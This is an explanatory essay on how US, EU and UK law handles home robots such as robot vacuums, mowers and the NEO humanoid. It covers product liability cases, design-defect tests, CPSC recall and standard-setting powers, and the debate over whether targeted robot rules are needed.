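# Regulating Home Robots: Product Liability, Safety Standards and the Case for Targeted Rules

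## What a home robot is and the two ways law controls product risk

A home robot is a consumer machine that senses its surroundings and moves or acts in or around a home without continuous human control. Most are robot vacuum cleaners. Robot lawn mowers and pool cleaners sell in the low millions a year, and a few companies now take orders for household humanoids, which have legs, arms and hands and are meant to do chores. Unlike cars and weapons, home robots mostly have no legal regime of their own. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, they fall under general law, meaning rules that apply to all or most consumer products. The same authority oversees toasters and robot vacuums, and a person injured by either sues under the same liability law. Lawyers, engineers and regulators disagree about whether general law is good enough for a machine that can walk around a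 kitchen and pick things up.

The definition above leaves out the machine's appearance. Barfield, Weng and Pagallo, in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, instead define humanoid robots by their human-like form and behaviour. They argue that the law has a gap because current and proposed rules do not address a robot's ability to show emotion or to pass for something it is not. Those abilities may well matter for deception and attachment, but for physical injury, a robot's appearance matters much less than its weight, speed and reach. The paper also notes that no current law recognises a robot as a legal person, so any claim for damage a robot causes must be made against a human being or a company.

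### Vacuum, mower and humanoid

The humanoid in this comparison is NEO, made by the robotics company 1X. The product page, 1X's *NEO*, lists its specifications. The entries for vacuums and mowers describe typical models.

| | Robot vacuum | Robot mower | Household humanoid (NEO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | A few kilograms | Often 10 to 20 kg | 30 kg (66 lb) |
| Speed | Below walking pace | Below walking pace | Walks at 1.4 m/s, runs at up to 6.2 m/s; hands move at up to 8 m/s |
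| Reach | The floor | The lawn, with spinning blades underneath | Roughly what a person 5 ft 6 in tall can reach |
| Sensors | Bumpers, often a laser scanner or camera | Satellite positioning, laser scanner or camera | Two cameras, four microphones |
| Network | Wi-Fi and a phone app | Phone app, sometimes a mobile connection | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, 5G |
| Control software | Mapping and route planning, some learned obstacle recognition | Much the same | A learned model that directs the whole body |
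| Remote operation | App commands, on some models a live camera view | App commands | 1X staff can supervise tasks; the owner can pilot it with a virtual-reality headset |
| Price | About $490 on average | Several hundred to several thousand dollars | $20,000, or $499 a month |

How hard a machine can hit depends on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. NEO has about 29 joules at a walk and nearly 580 at its top running speed. It can also fall over, and if the centre of mass of a 30 kg machine drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 235 joules, eight times the walking figure. A vacuum is harmless once switched off, but a machine that balances on two legs may topple when it loses power. 1X has tried to reduce the danger with a soft polymer body, covered joints and light tendon drives. By its own figures, NEO has a head injury criterion below 250, a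 crash-test score calculated from how sharply and for how long a head accelerates.

What a robot can reach determines which hazards it poses. A vacuum can hit a toe, a cable or a sleeping cat, and a mower adds the danger of blades. Engineers can list those dangers and write a test for most of them. A complete list of tests is much harder to write for NEO, which can carry 55 lb and could cause most kinds of household accidents, including ones involving hot pans or stairs.

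1X says that NEO arrives with basic autonomy and gains abilities over time, so after a year in a home its software has changed and it is no longer quite the machine that passed its factory tests. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. The paper classes mowers and vacuums as limited systems and tidying humanoids as prototypes.

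When NEO does not know a chore, an employee of 1X can supervise it remotely at a time the owner has booked. If the robot drops a pan because of the employee's error, the cause is human carelessness, but if the software was in control, the question is whether the product was defective. An injured visitor may need the robot's records to find out which happened.

The boundaries between these machines are not fixed. Roborock (2026), the largest maker of robot vacuums, has shown a model, the Saros Rover, with two wheeled legs meant to take it beyond flat floors.

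### How many there are

The vast majority of home robots are small, cheap machines. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) put 2024 sales of consumer robots at close to 20.1 million, 97% of them for domestic tasks. It registered 536 sales of robots for care at home. The research firm IDC counts differently, and its *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) put 2025 shipments of home cleaning robots, including mowers, at 32.72 million. Nearly three-quarters, or about 24 million, were vacuums. Shipments of mowers that need no boundary wire reached 1.32 million, 66.2% of all robot mowers, which implies a total near 2 million. Mower shipments grew by 63.8% in the year, compared with 20.1% for home cleaning robots as a whole.

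The average vacuum price in the table comes from IDC's figures for the second quarter of 2026, which cover 7.885 million vacuums worth $3.89 billion. 박 (2026) reported these figures in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%* for the Korean outlet iNews24.

Humanoid shipments are tiny by comparison, and few of the machines go to homes. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put worldwide shipments at just over 22,000 in the first half of the year. More than 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, roughly 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That leaves about 3%, some 660 machines, for every other use, including housework, although a few of the entertainment and research models may also be in private homes. Shipments for the first nine months passed 38,000,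 according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), with most of the growth coming from shops, theme parks and public spaces. Forecasts for the whole of 2026 range from Counterpoint's 50,000 or more to the 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues cite.

1X promised to make its first home deliveries in 2026, and OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gave the end of that year as the target for the first private customers in the US. In *Year of the Robot* (2026), a podcast episode from the US law firm Paul, Weiss, Katherine Forrest gave lower prices for two other humanoids, $5,999 for Booster Robotics' K1 Geek and $4,999 for Unitree's R1, though neither does much housework in its basic form. A $5,000 humanoid can fall on someone as easily as a $20,000 one, so price is a poor guide to risk.

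### Rules before sale and liability after harm

Law controls the risk from products like these in two main ways. It sets requirements that a product must meet before anyone may sell it, and it makes the maker pay if the product hurts someone.

Rules that apply before sale usually rest on technical standards. A voluntary standard is a safety specification, usually written by an industry-led committee, that no law requires a maker to follow. Many makers follow one anyway, because retailers and insurers expect it and because ignoring it would make them harder to defend in court. A mandatory standard is one that a product must meet to be sold lawfully. For example, the US requires the blade of a walk-behind lawn mower to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle. Such a rule can depend closely on the design its drafters had in mind, and this one does not fit a robot mower,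 which has no handle.

EU legislation sets broad safety requirements, and committees then write harmonised standards that fill in the detail. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may make a product safe in another way, but must then show that its method works. The procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements is called conformity assessment. Makers carry it out themselves for most household goods, but an outside body must take part for some riskier ones.

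Liability gives makers a financial reason to prevent injuries, and it does not require anyone to foresee the particular hazard. In an invented example, a blade guard costs $5 a machine, and without it one machine in 10,000 causes an injury that costs $100,000. The expected cost of injuries is then $10 a machine, and a maker that has to pay all of it will fit the guard. But if only one victim in four brings a successful claim, the maker expects to pay $2.50 a machine and saves money by leaving the guard off. Much of the argument over home robots is about the share of victims who bring successful claims.

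Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Claimants can sue in negligence or strict liability, and often do both. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people whom one's conduct could foreseeably hurt. Negligence also covers people who did not make the product, such as a careless repairer or an owner who starts a mower among small children. In strict liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, and the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful.

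A defect is a flaw in manufacture, design or warnings that makes a product less safe than the law requires. A badly assembled battery is a manufacturing defect and affects a few units. Blades that a child's fingers can reach are a design defect and affect every unit. A manual that doesn't mention the blades is a warning defect. Strict liability is less strict than it sounds for design defects, because many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is much like asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

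Recalls fall between the two methods. They deal with products already in people's homes, but nobody has to wait for an injury or prove a claim, and the remedy reaches every owner at once. For a connected robot, the remedy may be an overnight software update, if the fault is in the software and the maker is still in business.

### Who enforces what

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
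|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of household goods | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | National market surveillance authorities, applying EU rules | Office for Product Safety and Standards; local Trading Standards officers |
| Recalls | CPSC, mostly by agreement with the maker | National authorities, which can order them | The same two bodies, which can order them |
| Security of connected devices | Federal Trade Commission, against unfair or deceptive practices | National authorities, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Office for Product Safety and Standards |
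| Compensation | Courts, mainly under state law | National courts, under national versions of the Product Liability Directive | Courts, under negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 |

The American rules are the most fragmented. Forrest concludes that robots have no single scheme, and lists product safety rules, workplace safety rules, the Food and Drug Administration if the robot is a medical device, the federal road safety agency if it carries people or goods, and each state's product liability law. Which agency regulates a robot depends largely on what the robot is for. According to Paul, Weiss, the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, moved at the end of July 2026 to ban new imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, citing security. An ordinary robot vacuum does not need safety approval from any of these bodies before it goes on sale.

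Europe regulates more before sale, and increasingly so. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) counts at least five overlapping EU frameworks for consumer robots. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires makers to monitor products after sale and correct problems. From January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation will impose tougher conformity assessment on robots whose behaviour evolves. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Britain has moved more slowly. It has basic security rules for connected devices, including a ban on shared default passwords, but Osborne Clarke notes that the 1987 Act does not address software or AI, and the Law Commission is still reviewing it.

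### The chainsaw

A chainsaw can maim its user in a second, and an adult can buy one without a licence in all three jurisdictions, but it is still regulated. In the US, the CPSC can seek a recall, makers follow a voluntary standard against kickback (the sudden jerk of the bar towards the user), and an injured buyer can sue under state law. In the EU, the saw must meet the general requirements for machinery. It is also on a short list of machines whose makers must bring in an outside body if they depart from the harmonised standards. Product liability applies there too. If the saw is for work, the employer has duties as well. Almost all of these rules are general, and the few specific to chainsaws are part of general machinery law.

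Defenders of the present system can reasonably say that a robot vacuum is far less dangerous than a chainsaw. But a chainsaw cuts while somebody holds the trigger, and that person has every reason to be careful. A home robot may work while its owner is out, so more of the care has to come from its manufacturer.

There are three main views on how to regulate home robots. Some people think general law is enough, because liability gives makers a reason to be careful, safety authorities can recall dangerous products, and voluntary standards can keep up with new designs better than legislation can. Others would keep general law but revise it for software and AI, so that programs count as products, makers are liable for their updates, and injured people do not lose their cases merely because nobody outside the company can explain what the robot did. A third group wants targeted rules, which are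 binding requirements for one named kind of product, because it thinks a strong, mobile machine with learned behaviour differs too much from ordinary appliances to be governed by the same law. China is planning standards specifically for such machines.

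## The case for relying on product liability law

People who think general law is enough for home robots rely mainly on product liability law. It covers a product from its first sale, even if regulators don't yet know the product exists. If one of 1X's first humanoids broke a visitor's wrist in Ohio, the visitor could sue without waiting for a legislature to act. Judges adapt the law to new products using the facts of real accidents, while people who write rules in advance have to guess which accidents will happen.

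### The law of the horse

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996). Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, recalled that a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school was proud that it offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses, but a student would learn more about injury law from a general course than from reading every kicking case, because the principles that decide those cases have little to do with horses. Easterbrook thought lawmakers should take the same approach to computers. He argued that lawyers' predictions about technology are usually wrong ("The blind are not good trailblazers"), so they should get the general law right and then apply it.

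Easterbrook was writing about copyright and other intellectual property on computer networks, and only part of his argument applies to robots. He wanted clear property rights so that authors and users could negotiate arrangements that no legislator would have thought of. A robot's buyer can bargain in a loose sense, by paying more for a safer model, but a visiting child has made no such bargain. His warning about legislating for technology we understand poorly applies better. A home robot law from 2015 would probably have covered vacuums and mowers and missed humanoids. He also said that nobody knew whether much of the existing copyright law was good, so a person can accept the horse argument and still want to amend product liability law.

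Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest current case for relying on product liability law in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that changes to the law in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and he sees nothing fundamentally new in AI systems, whether in cars, hospitals or homes. Existing law already holds makers liable for defects and users liable for careless use, and juries decide what was reasonable. He distrusts technology-specific rules partly because officials cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that a good rule needs, and partly because large companies can shape such rules in their own favour. Rules are also slow and legally risky for US agencies to revise, so early mistakes tend to stay in place.

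He offers the history of the elevator as a warning. Courts at first applied ordinary negligence law, which required builders to use sound materials and reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, New York barred women from operating one before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required operators to be licensed, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules look silly now, but early statutes also covered rope strength and brakes, and judging them would require knowing how many falls they prevented.

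A case cited in one of Dickinson's own footnotes complicates his argument. In 1895, Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the claimant had no contract with the company. General law covered elevators from the start, but it did not yet give injured passengers much basis for suing the manufacturer.

Others make parts of the same argument. Huddleston's *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra* (2025) applies Easterbrook's reasoning to AI and free speech, and would keep special laws for questions that are truly new or for cases where existing law stops people from using AI to express themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, warns that rules for one technology can be both too broad and too narrow. For instance, a ban on home robots that move faster than a slow walk would outlaw a fast foam toy but permit a slow machine carrying boiling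 water. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay about software that acts on a user's behalf, argues that no small group can foresee every complication.

Some officials have taken a similar view. Dickinson quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, who called for "regulatory humility" in 2014 as a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The robotics industry's position is less clear. According to *Association for Advancing Automation (A3) releases vision for US national robotics strategy* in Today's Medical Developments, the trade body has asked Congress for a federal robotics office and a commission of industry and academic leaders. An office that coordinates policy is compatible with almost any view of liability, so the request does not show that A3 agrees with Dickinson.

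### The Shopsmith

Courts took decades to remove the obstacle that defeated the elevator claim in Wisconsin. The decisive case involved a Shopsmith, a home power tool that worked as a saw, drill and lathe, which William Greenman's wife gave him for Christmas in 1955. In 1957 he bought the attachments he needed to make a chalice. He had worked on the piece of wood several times without trouble when it flew out of the lathe and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the machine's set screws were inadequate, so normal vibration let one part of the lathe gradually move away from the wood, and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. The jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer.

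The manufacturer appealed, arguing that Greenman had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give notice of a breach of warranty, meaning a broken promise about the quality of the goods. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California rejected that defence. He held that a manufacturer that puts a product on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. Because this liability does not depend on a contract, it did not matter that Greenman's wife had bought the tool, or whether he had chosen it because of the brochure. Traynor wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries instead of people who were "powerless to protect themselves".

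The opinion is good evidence that liability law adapts. Traynor could cite a long line of earlier cases, beginning with bad food and moving on to bottles, a grinding wheel, a vaccine, hair dye, a surgical pin, cars and an aeroplane. Judges had extended liability to each new product by asking whether a defect in it would be about as dangerous as a defect in the last, and courts need no new principle to do the same for robot vacuums.

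Most states followed California. The rule covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, so it can apply to retailers as well as manufacturers, and to rentals such as a humanoid at $499 a month. Minnesota lets a retailer out of a strict liability claim once it has identified the manufacturer, but the claimant can bring the retailer back if the manufacturer no longer exists, cannot pay or is beyond the reach of the state's courts. That could matter a good deal to someone hurt by a robot from a failed start-up.

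### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of state law called Restatements, which courts may follow or ignore. In *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, Steenson (1998) goes through the Institute's product liability rules section by section.

Under those rules, any departure from the intended design is a manufacturing defect, however careful the maker was. Liability is this strict partly because a company chooses how much to spend on quality control, knowing that a predictable number of flawed units will get through, and partly because a victim would struggle to prove what went wrong in the factory. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.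 The same test applies to instructions and warnings, with better ones in place of a better design.

CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school casebook, reports that courts have widely adopted the Restatement (Third)'s three categories of defect, but that requiring claimants to propose an alternative design is controversial. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex*, Pennsylvania's highest court refused to adopt the Restatement (Third), although it drew on some of its principles. A home robot sold nationwide therefore faces somewhat different tests from state to state.

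These invented examples apply the categories to three machines.

| | Robot vacuum | Chainsaw | Household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | One unit has a dead drop sensor and falls downstairs onto someone | One saw has a cracked chain brake, which fails during kickback | One robot has a badly fixed tendon in its arm and drops a hot pan |
| Design defect | Every unit has a gap beside the brush that can trap a toddler's finger | The model has no chain brake, though rival saws do | Every unit goes limp when its battery runs out, instead of sitting down first |
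| Warning defect | The manual does not mention that dust can blind the drop sensors | The manual does not explain that contact at the tip of the bar can cause kickback | The seller does not tell buyers that the robot may mistake a child for an adult |

Product liability law applies easily to a chainsaw because, apart from wear, it is the same object on the day of the accident as on the day of sale. The law applies nearly as easily to most vacuums. Lawyers start to disagree about humanoids. Ian Stewart, a litigator writing for the insurance claims publication CLM, thinks that all three types of claim apply to home robots but that "none fits cleanly". He asks which design a claimant is challenging if the robot keeps learning in its owner's home. Learning after sale also complicates the timing, because under the Restatement the defect must exist when the product is sold or distributed.

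Defenders of general law can fairly reply that, before the sale, the company chose to sell a machine that learns and chose what limits to put on its learning. If a humanoid learns in one household to carry knives point first, the defect is the missing limit. A fault introduced by a software update a year later is harder to fit into strict liability, though the claimant could still argue that the company was negligent in sending the update.

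Stewart expects failure-to-warn claims to be the easiest to bring. He says NEO ships at roughly 60 to 70% autonomy, so buyers need to know what the robot can do on its own and who may be watching. If a remote operator carelessly injures somebody, the operator's employer generally has to pay.

### How safe a design has to be

Jurors can judge a badly made unit by comparing it with a good one, but they cannot judge a design that way, so courts have had to develop other tests, including two in California.

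Ray Barker was working a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when his load of lumber seemed to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs, a roll bar and seat belts, among other things. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience and said the machine was unsuitable for steep ground. The jury found for the manufacturer, but in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) the Supreme Court of California reversed the result because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. The court replaced that question with two others, and a claimant can win on either.

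Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which the court called risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. The court reasoned that manufacturers hold most of the technical information. Under the Restatement (Third), the claimant has to show a better design, which is much harder for one person suing a robot company.

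The Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) narrowed the consumer-expectations test. Terri Soule's ankles broke in a collision that drove a wheel of her Camaro backwards into the floor under her feet, and a jury awarded her $1.65 million. The court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only where everyday experience tells users how safe the product should be. Ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular angled collision. The award still stood because both sides had in practice fought the case over expert evidence.

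However, the judges refused to rule out the test for every complex product. They discussed an earlier appeal about a metal loading-dock plate that suddenly flew apart hours after a forklift had hit it. The appeal court in that case imagined a juror thinking, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." Jurors would probably react the same way to a humanoid that punches its sleeping owner. But a case about a humanoid that trips on a rug while carrying soup would need the risk-utility test and a good deal of expert evidence, because few people know how well a two-legged robot ought to cope with rugs.

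Under *Barker*, a design can meet consumer expectations and still fail the risk-utility test, so a humanoid that falls over may still be defective even if everyone expects humanoids to fall. Many claimants will depend on the risk-utility test anyway. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility.

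### A $30 sensor

An invented example shows the arithmetic behind the risk-utility test. A company sells 100,000 robots without a contact sensor that would stop them when they touch someone. The sensor costs $30, so fitting it to every robot would have cost $3 million. Over the robots' working lives, it would have prevented 40 injuries at an average cost of $150,000 each, or $6 million in all. Because the sensor would have saved twice what it cost, the company will have trouble defending the design without it.

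The comparison has to cover the whole fleet, because the company would have to fit the sensor to all 100,000 robots and doing so would prevent all 40 injuries. On that basis, the sensor costs $30 per robot and saves $60 in injury costs. A claimant's lawyer may wrongly compare one $30 part with one $150,000 injury, which makes almost any cheap part look compulsory, and the company may wrongly compare the full $3 million with the one injury in front of the jury.

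With these figures, the result changes if the sensor prevents fewer than 20 injuries or has drawbacks. If it often stops the robot for no reason, and owners lose $40 worth of use on each machine, the total cost rises to $7 million and the design without the sensor is better. In a real case, the two sides would argue over these numbers, and the company would usually have better data.

The example also shows how strict liability differs from negligence. Suppose that when the company chose the design, it had good reason to expect only 10 injuries, costing $1.5 million. It would then have been reasonable to leave out a $3 million precaution, and a negligence claim should fail. In a strict liability case in California, the jury may judge the design with hindsight, so it can consider the 40 injuries that actually happened. Under the Restatement (Third), only foreseeable risks count, so the company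 would have a better chance.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Under the Restatement (Third), a court can infer a defect even when nobody can identify what failed, provided two conditions hold. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not, in the particular case, have resulted solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale. A robot vacuum that bursts into flames on its charging dock is a good candidate for this inference.

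Courts apply this rule strictly. Steenson describes *Cerepak v. Revlon* (1972), in which a deodorant bottle broke as a woman tried to twist off the cap. She and her mother testified that they had done nothing to cause it. The jury found Revlon negligent, but Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled against her because she still had the bottle and offered no expert evidence that it was defective. Courts have been more lenient about exploding drinks bottles, partly because the explosion often destroys the evidence.

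A humanoid that falls on a visitor is more like the case of the deodorant bottle. The machine usually survives, and its records may too, so a court may expect an expert to examine them, though learned software is far harder to examine than glass. A fall can also have causes other than a defect, such as a wet floor or a shove from a child. The inference will therefore help most with fires, detached parts and other failures that rarely happen to a sound product.

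### The maker's defences

A manufacturer does not have to warn about a danger that is obvious and generally known, so a chainsaw's manual need not explain that the chain cuts. An obvious danger can still be a design defect, however. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), a Supreme Court of California case about a power mower with an unguarded hole, a jury could still find the mower defective even though anyone could see the hole. The obvious-danger defence is weaker for robots, since nobody can tell by looking at a humanoid which objects it fails to recognise.

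Misuse is a defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Designers have to allow for a toddler sitting on a robot vacuum, but probably not for an owner who strips the guards off a robot mower and holds it up to trim a hedge. The line is harder to draw for a humanoid, because it is sold for chores in general. Advertising also widens the range of uses a company can foresee. In Greenman's case, the jury could treat the brochure's statements about the Shopsmith's rugged construction as binding promises.

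If the claimant was partly at fault, most states reduce the damages in proportion. A person who suffers $100,000 of harm and is 20% at fault receives $80,000. Some states bar a claim once the claimant's share reaches about half, and a few still bar negligence claims for any fault. The claimant's fault counts only if it contributed to the injury. Soule was apparently not wearing a seat belt, and the jury found her at fault, but it decided that her conduct had not caused the extra injuries she was suing over. By the same logic, a maker is not liable if the same injury would have happened without the defect.

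Even though a home robot often works unattended, Stewart expects manufacturers to argue that owners misused it or failed to supervise it, as he says happened in early cases over Tesla's Autopilot. The success of this defense will depend partly on the advertising. A company that told customers its robot would free up their time will have difficulty blaming them for not supervising it.

Manufacturers also point to safety standards. Under the Restatement (Third), a product whose design or warnings violate a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. Compliance counts in the manufacturer's favour, but a court can still find the product defective. The official comments allow an exception where the rule is recent, addresses the specific feature in dispute and resulted from a thorough, expert process.

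Voluntary standards carry less weight than that, and courts generally treat them as evidence of what the industry does. In a 1932 case about tugboats, Judge Learned Hand pointed out that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. In *Barker*, the loader's manufacturer argued that no competing loader with a similar lifting height had stabilising legs. If such arguments from industry practice always won, companies could set their own legal duties by agreeing to do very little. A standard may also be older than the product. One that tests a floor cleaner for overheating and electric shock is of little use for judging the safety of a machine with arms.

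People who favour liability count it as a strength that a company whose product has passed every test still has a reason to fix a danger the tests missed. For manufacturers, the drawback is that they can follow every published standard and still lose in court, and they find out what the law required only after somebody has been hurt.

### Losses outside product liability

Product liability does not cover every injury involving a product. The judges in *Barker* said their tests did not make manufacturers the insurers of everyone who gets hurt. If a well-designed robot with proper warnings injures someone and nobody was careless, the victim or the victim's own insurer bears the cost.

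Product liability law also mostly excludes purely financial loss. Under the Restatement (Third), a claimant can recover lost wages and similar sums if they result from an injury or from damage to property other than the product itself. If a $20,000 humanoid falls downstairs and breaks a piano, the owner can claim for the piano. If the fall damages only the robot, the owner has to rely on sales law and the warranty, and the company may have limited its responsibility in the contract. An owner whose robot stops working because the manufacturer has shut down its servers is in the same position. Most courts apply this rule even when the defect was dangerous but happened to hurt nobody.

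Software companies have long used contracts to avoid paying for lost work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS 2009) argued that the law could not treat a robot that crashes into a person like a word processor that crashes and loses a document. American courts do treat physical injury differently. A home robot can cause both kinds of harm, though, and product liability covers only physical injury.

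Most privacy harm also falls outside product liability law. A robot that films a guest in the bathroom and uploads the video has caused no bodily injury or property damage. As Stewart explains in CLM, such claims depend on other laws, including about 20 state privacy regimes and a federal rule that requires a parent's consent before a company collects data online from children under 13. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects faceprints and similar data, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation. Easterbrook's argument counts against the Illinois statute because it deals with one kind of technology, but a guest in Illinois would have a much weaker claim without it.

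## The case for general safety authorities and voluntary standards

Liability law does little until somebody gets hurt, so people who think general law is enough also rely on safety authorities and the committees that write voluntary standards. They think these bodies can together deal with a new machine without a home robot act.

Some robot makers favour this arrangement. Peggy Johnson, who runs Agility Robotics, wants US policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation, according to the French robotics news site Le Fil Robotique (*Robots humanoïdes*, 2026). Her company makes a humanoid for warehouses, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Chainsaws, lawn mowers and table saws provide better evidence. The CPSC considered a mandatory standard for each, with very different results.

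### What the CPSC can do about a new product

Congress created the CPSC in 1972. The agency's main statute, the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (CPSC, 2011), covers any article made or distributed for consumers to use in or around a home, at school or in recreation. Most of the exceptions are products regulated under other laws, such as motor vehicles, firearms, aircraft, medicines and food. The act defines covered products by their use instead of listing them, so robots did not have to be added. The agency had authority over NEO as soon as 1X began distributing it for sale to households.

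A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must report to the agency if it learns that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The report is due within 24 hours of the company obtaining information that reasonably supports such a conclusion, according to *CPSC Compliance*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The agency's rules allow about ten working days to investigate an unclear case first. The 24 hours can start when an ordinary employee receives the information, if that person should be able to understand its importance. A 1X employee who is supervising a chore remotely and sees the robot knock a child over would probably qualify, whereas a toaster manufacturer usually learns of an accident only when someone complains.

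The public sees few of these reports. Under the act, the CPSC may not publish one unless it has started proceedings over the product, accepted a settlement, received the company's consent or found that public safety requires disclosure. Before it releases other information that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally give the company 15 days to comment. A lack of published complaints about a robot is therefore weak evidence that its maker has received none.

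If a defect creates a substantial hazard, the agency can order the maker to notify buyers and to repair the product, replace it or refund its price. It must hold a formal hearing first, which is one reason it negotiates nearly all recalls. If the danger is imminent, it can go straight to federal court.

The CPSC can also seek civil penalties of up to $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series, according to the Federal Register's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The agency has to adjust these caps every five years, so new amounts are due in January 2027. Many of the largest penalties are for late reporting. Johnson Health Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million, about 98% of the cap for a related series, for failing to promptly report a treadmill defect that injured over 70 people. The Office of Senator Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026)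 uses that case to argue for heavier penalties.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls the present caps a cost of doing business. It quotes a 2021 warning from Peter Feldman, now the CPSC's acting chairman, that the caps might be too low to deal with large online sellers. For home robots, the deterrent depends heavily on the size of the company. The series cap is about 0.4% of worldwide spending on robot vacuums in the second quarter of 2026, but it is also the price of roughly 860 NEOs, and losing that much could put a start-up out of business.

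### The 1981 amendments

The CPSC can also write mandatory standards, but in 1981 Congress made them much harder to issue. *15 USC 2056* requires the agency to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and makers are likely to comply with it in substantial numbers.

Even if no voluntary standard is good enough, the agency must still make the findings required by the U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* before it can issue its own rule. It has to assess the risk, the number of products affected and the rule's effect on their usefulness, cost and availability. It must also find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk and is in the public interest. The benefits must bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and the rule must impose the least burdensome requirement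 that would adequately reduce the risk. The agency publishes a cost-benefit analysis with the proposal and another with the final rule, which opponents can then challenge in court.

These findings are especially hard to make for a new product. In a hypothetical example, one humanoid in 200 seriously injures somebody each year, each injury costs $150,000, and a mandatory standard would prevent all of them. With 1,000 robots in use, the standard would save $750,000 a year, so the CPSC could hardly justify it if testing and redesign cost the industry $2 million a year. With 100,000 robots, it would save $75 million a year and be easy to justify. Each robot is equally dangerous to the people who live with it in both cases. The statute does not require the CPSC to wait for injuries, but the agency needs some basis for its estimates and usually relies on injury records.

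Defenders of the amendments would reply that an agency should wait for evidence before it mandates a design, and that the CPSC could still recall an unsafe model in the meantime.

A 1990 provision limits the agency's duty to rely on voluntary industry standards. The agency may end a rulemaking in favour of such a standard only if the responsible organisation has given it final approval, so a draft standard is not enough.

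A mandatory standard for one kind of product is a targeted rule, even though the CPSC writes it under a general statute. People who trust the agency can therefore accept some targeted rules. They argue that the CPSC can decide when one is necessary without a new act of Congress.

### Chainsaw kickback

The CPSC began work on a rule to limit chainsaw kickback, and manufacturers responded by developing their own standard. The agency ended its rulemaking in the mid-1980s, once the American National Standards Institute's standard B175.1 covered kickback.

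B175.1 limits how far a chainsaw's bar may swing during kickback. A test machine provokes kickback, and a computer program calculates the angle from the measurements. For saws with engines smaller than 3.8 cubic inches (62 cc), which include most household models, the angle may not exceed 45 degrees. These saws also need at least two devices that reduce the danger, such as a chain brake, a low-kickback chain or a bar with a smaller tip. Larger saws need at least one.

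The manufacturers had good reason to cooperate. The agency was already considering a rule, several devices could meet the limit, and no single company controlled all of them. The standard also covered one well-understood movement that a laboratory could reproduce.

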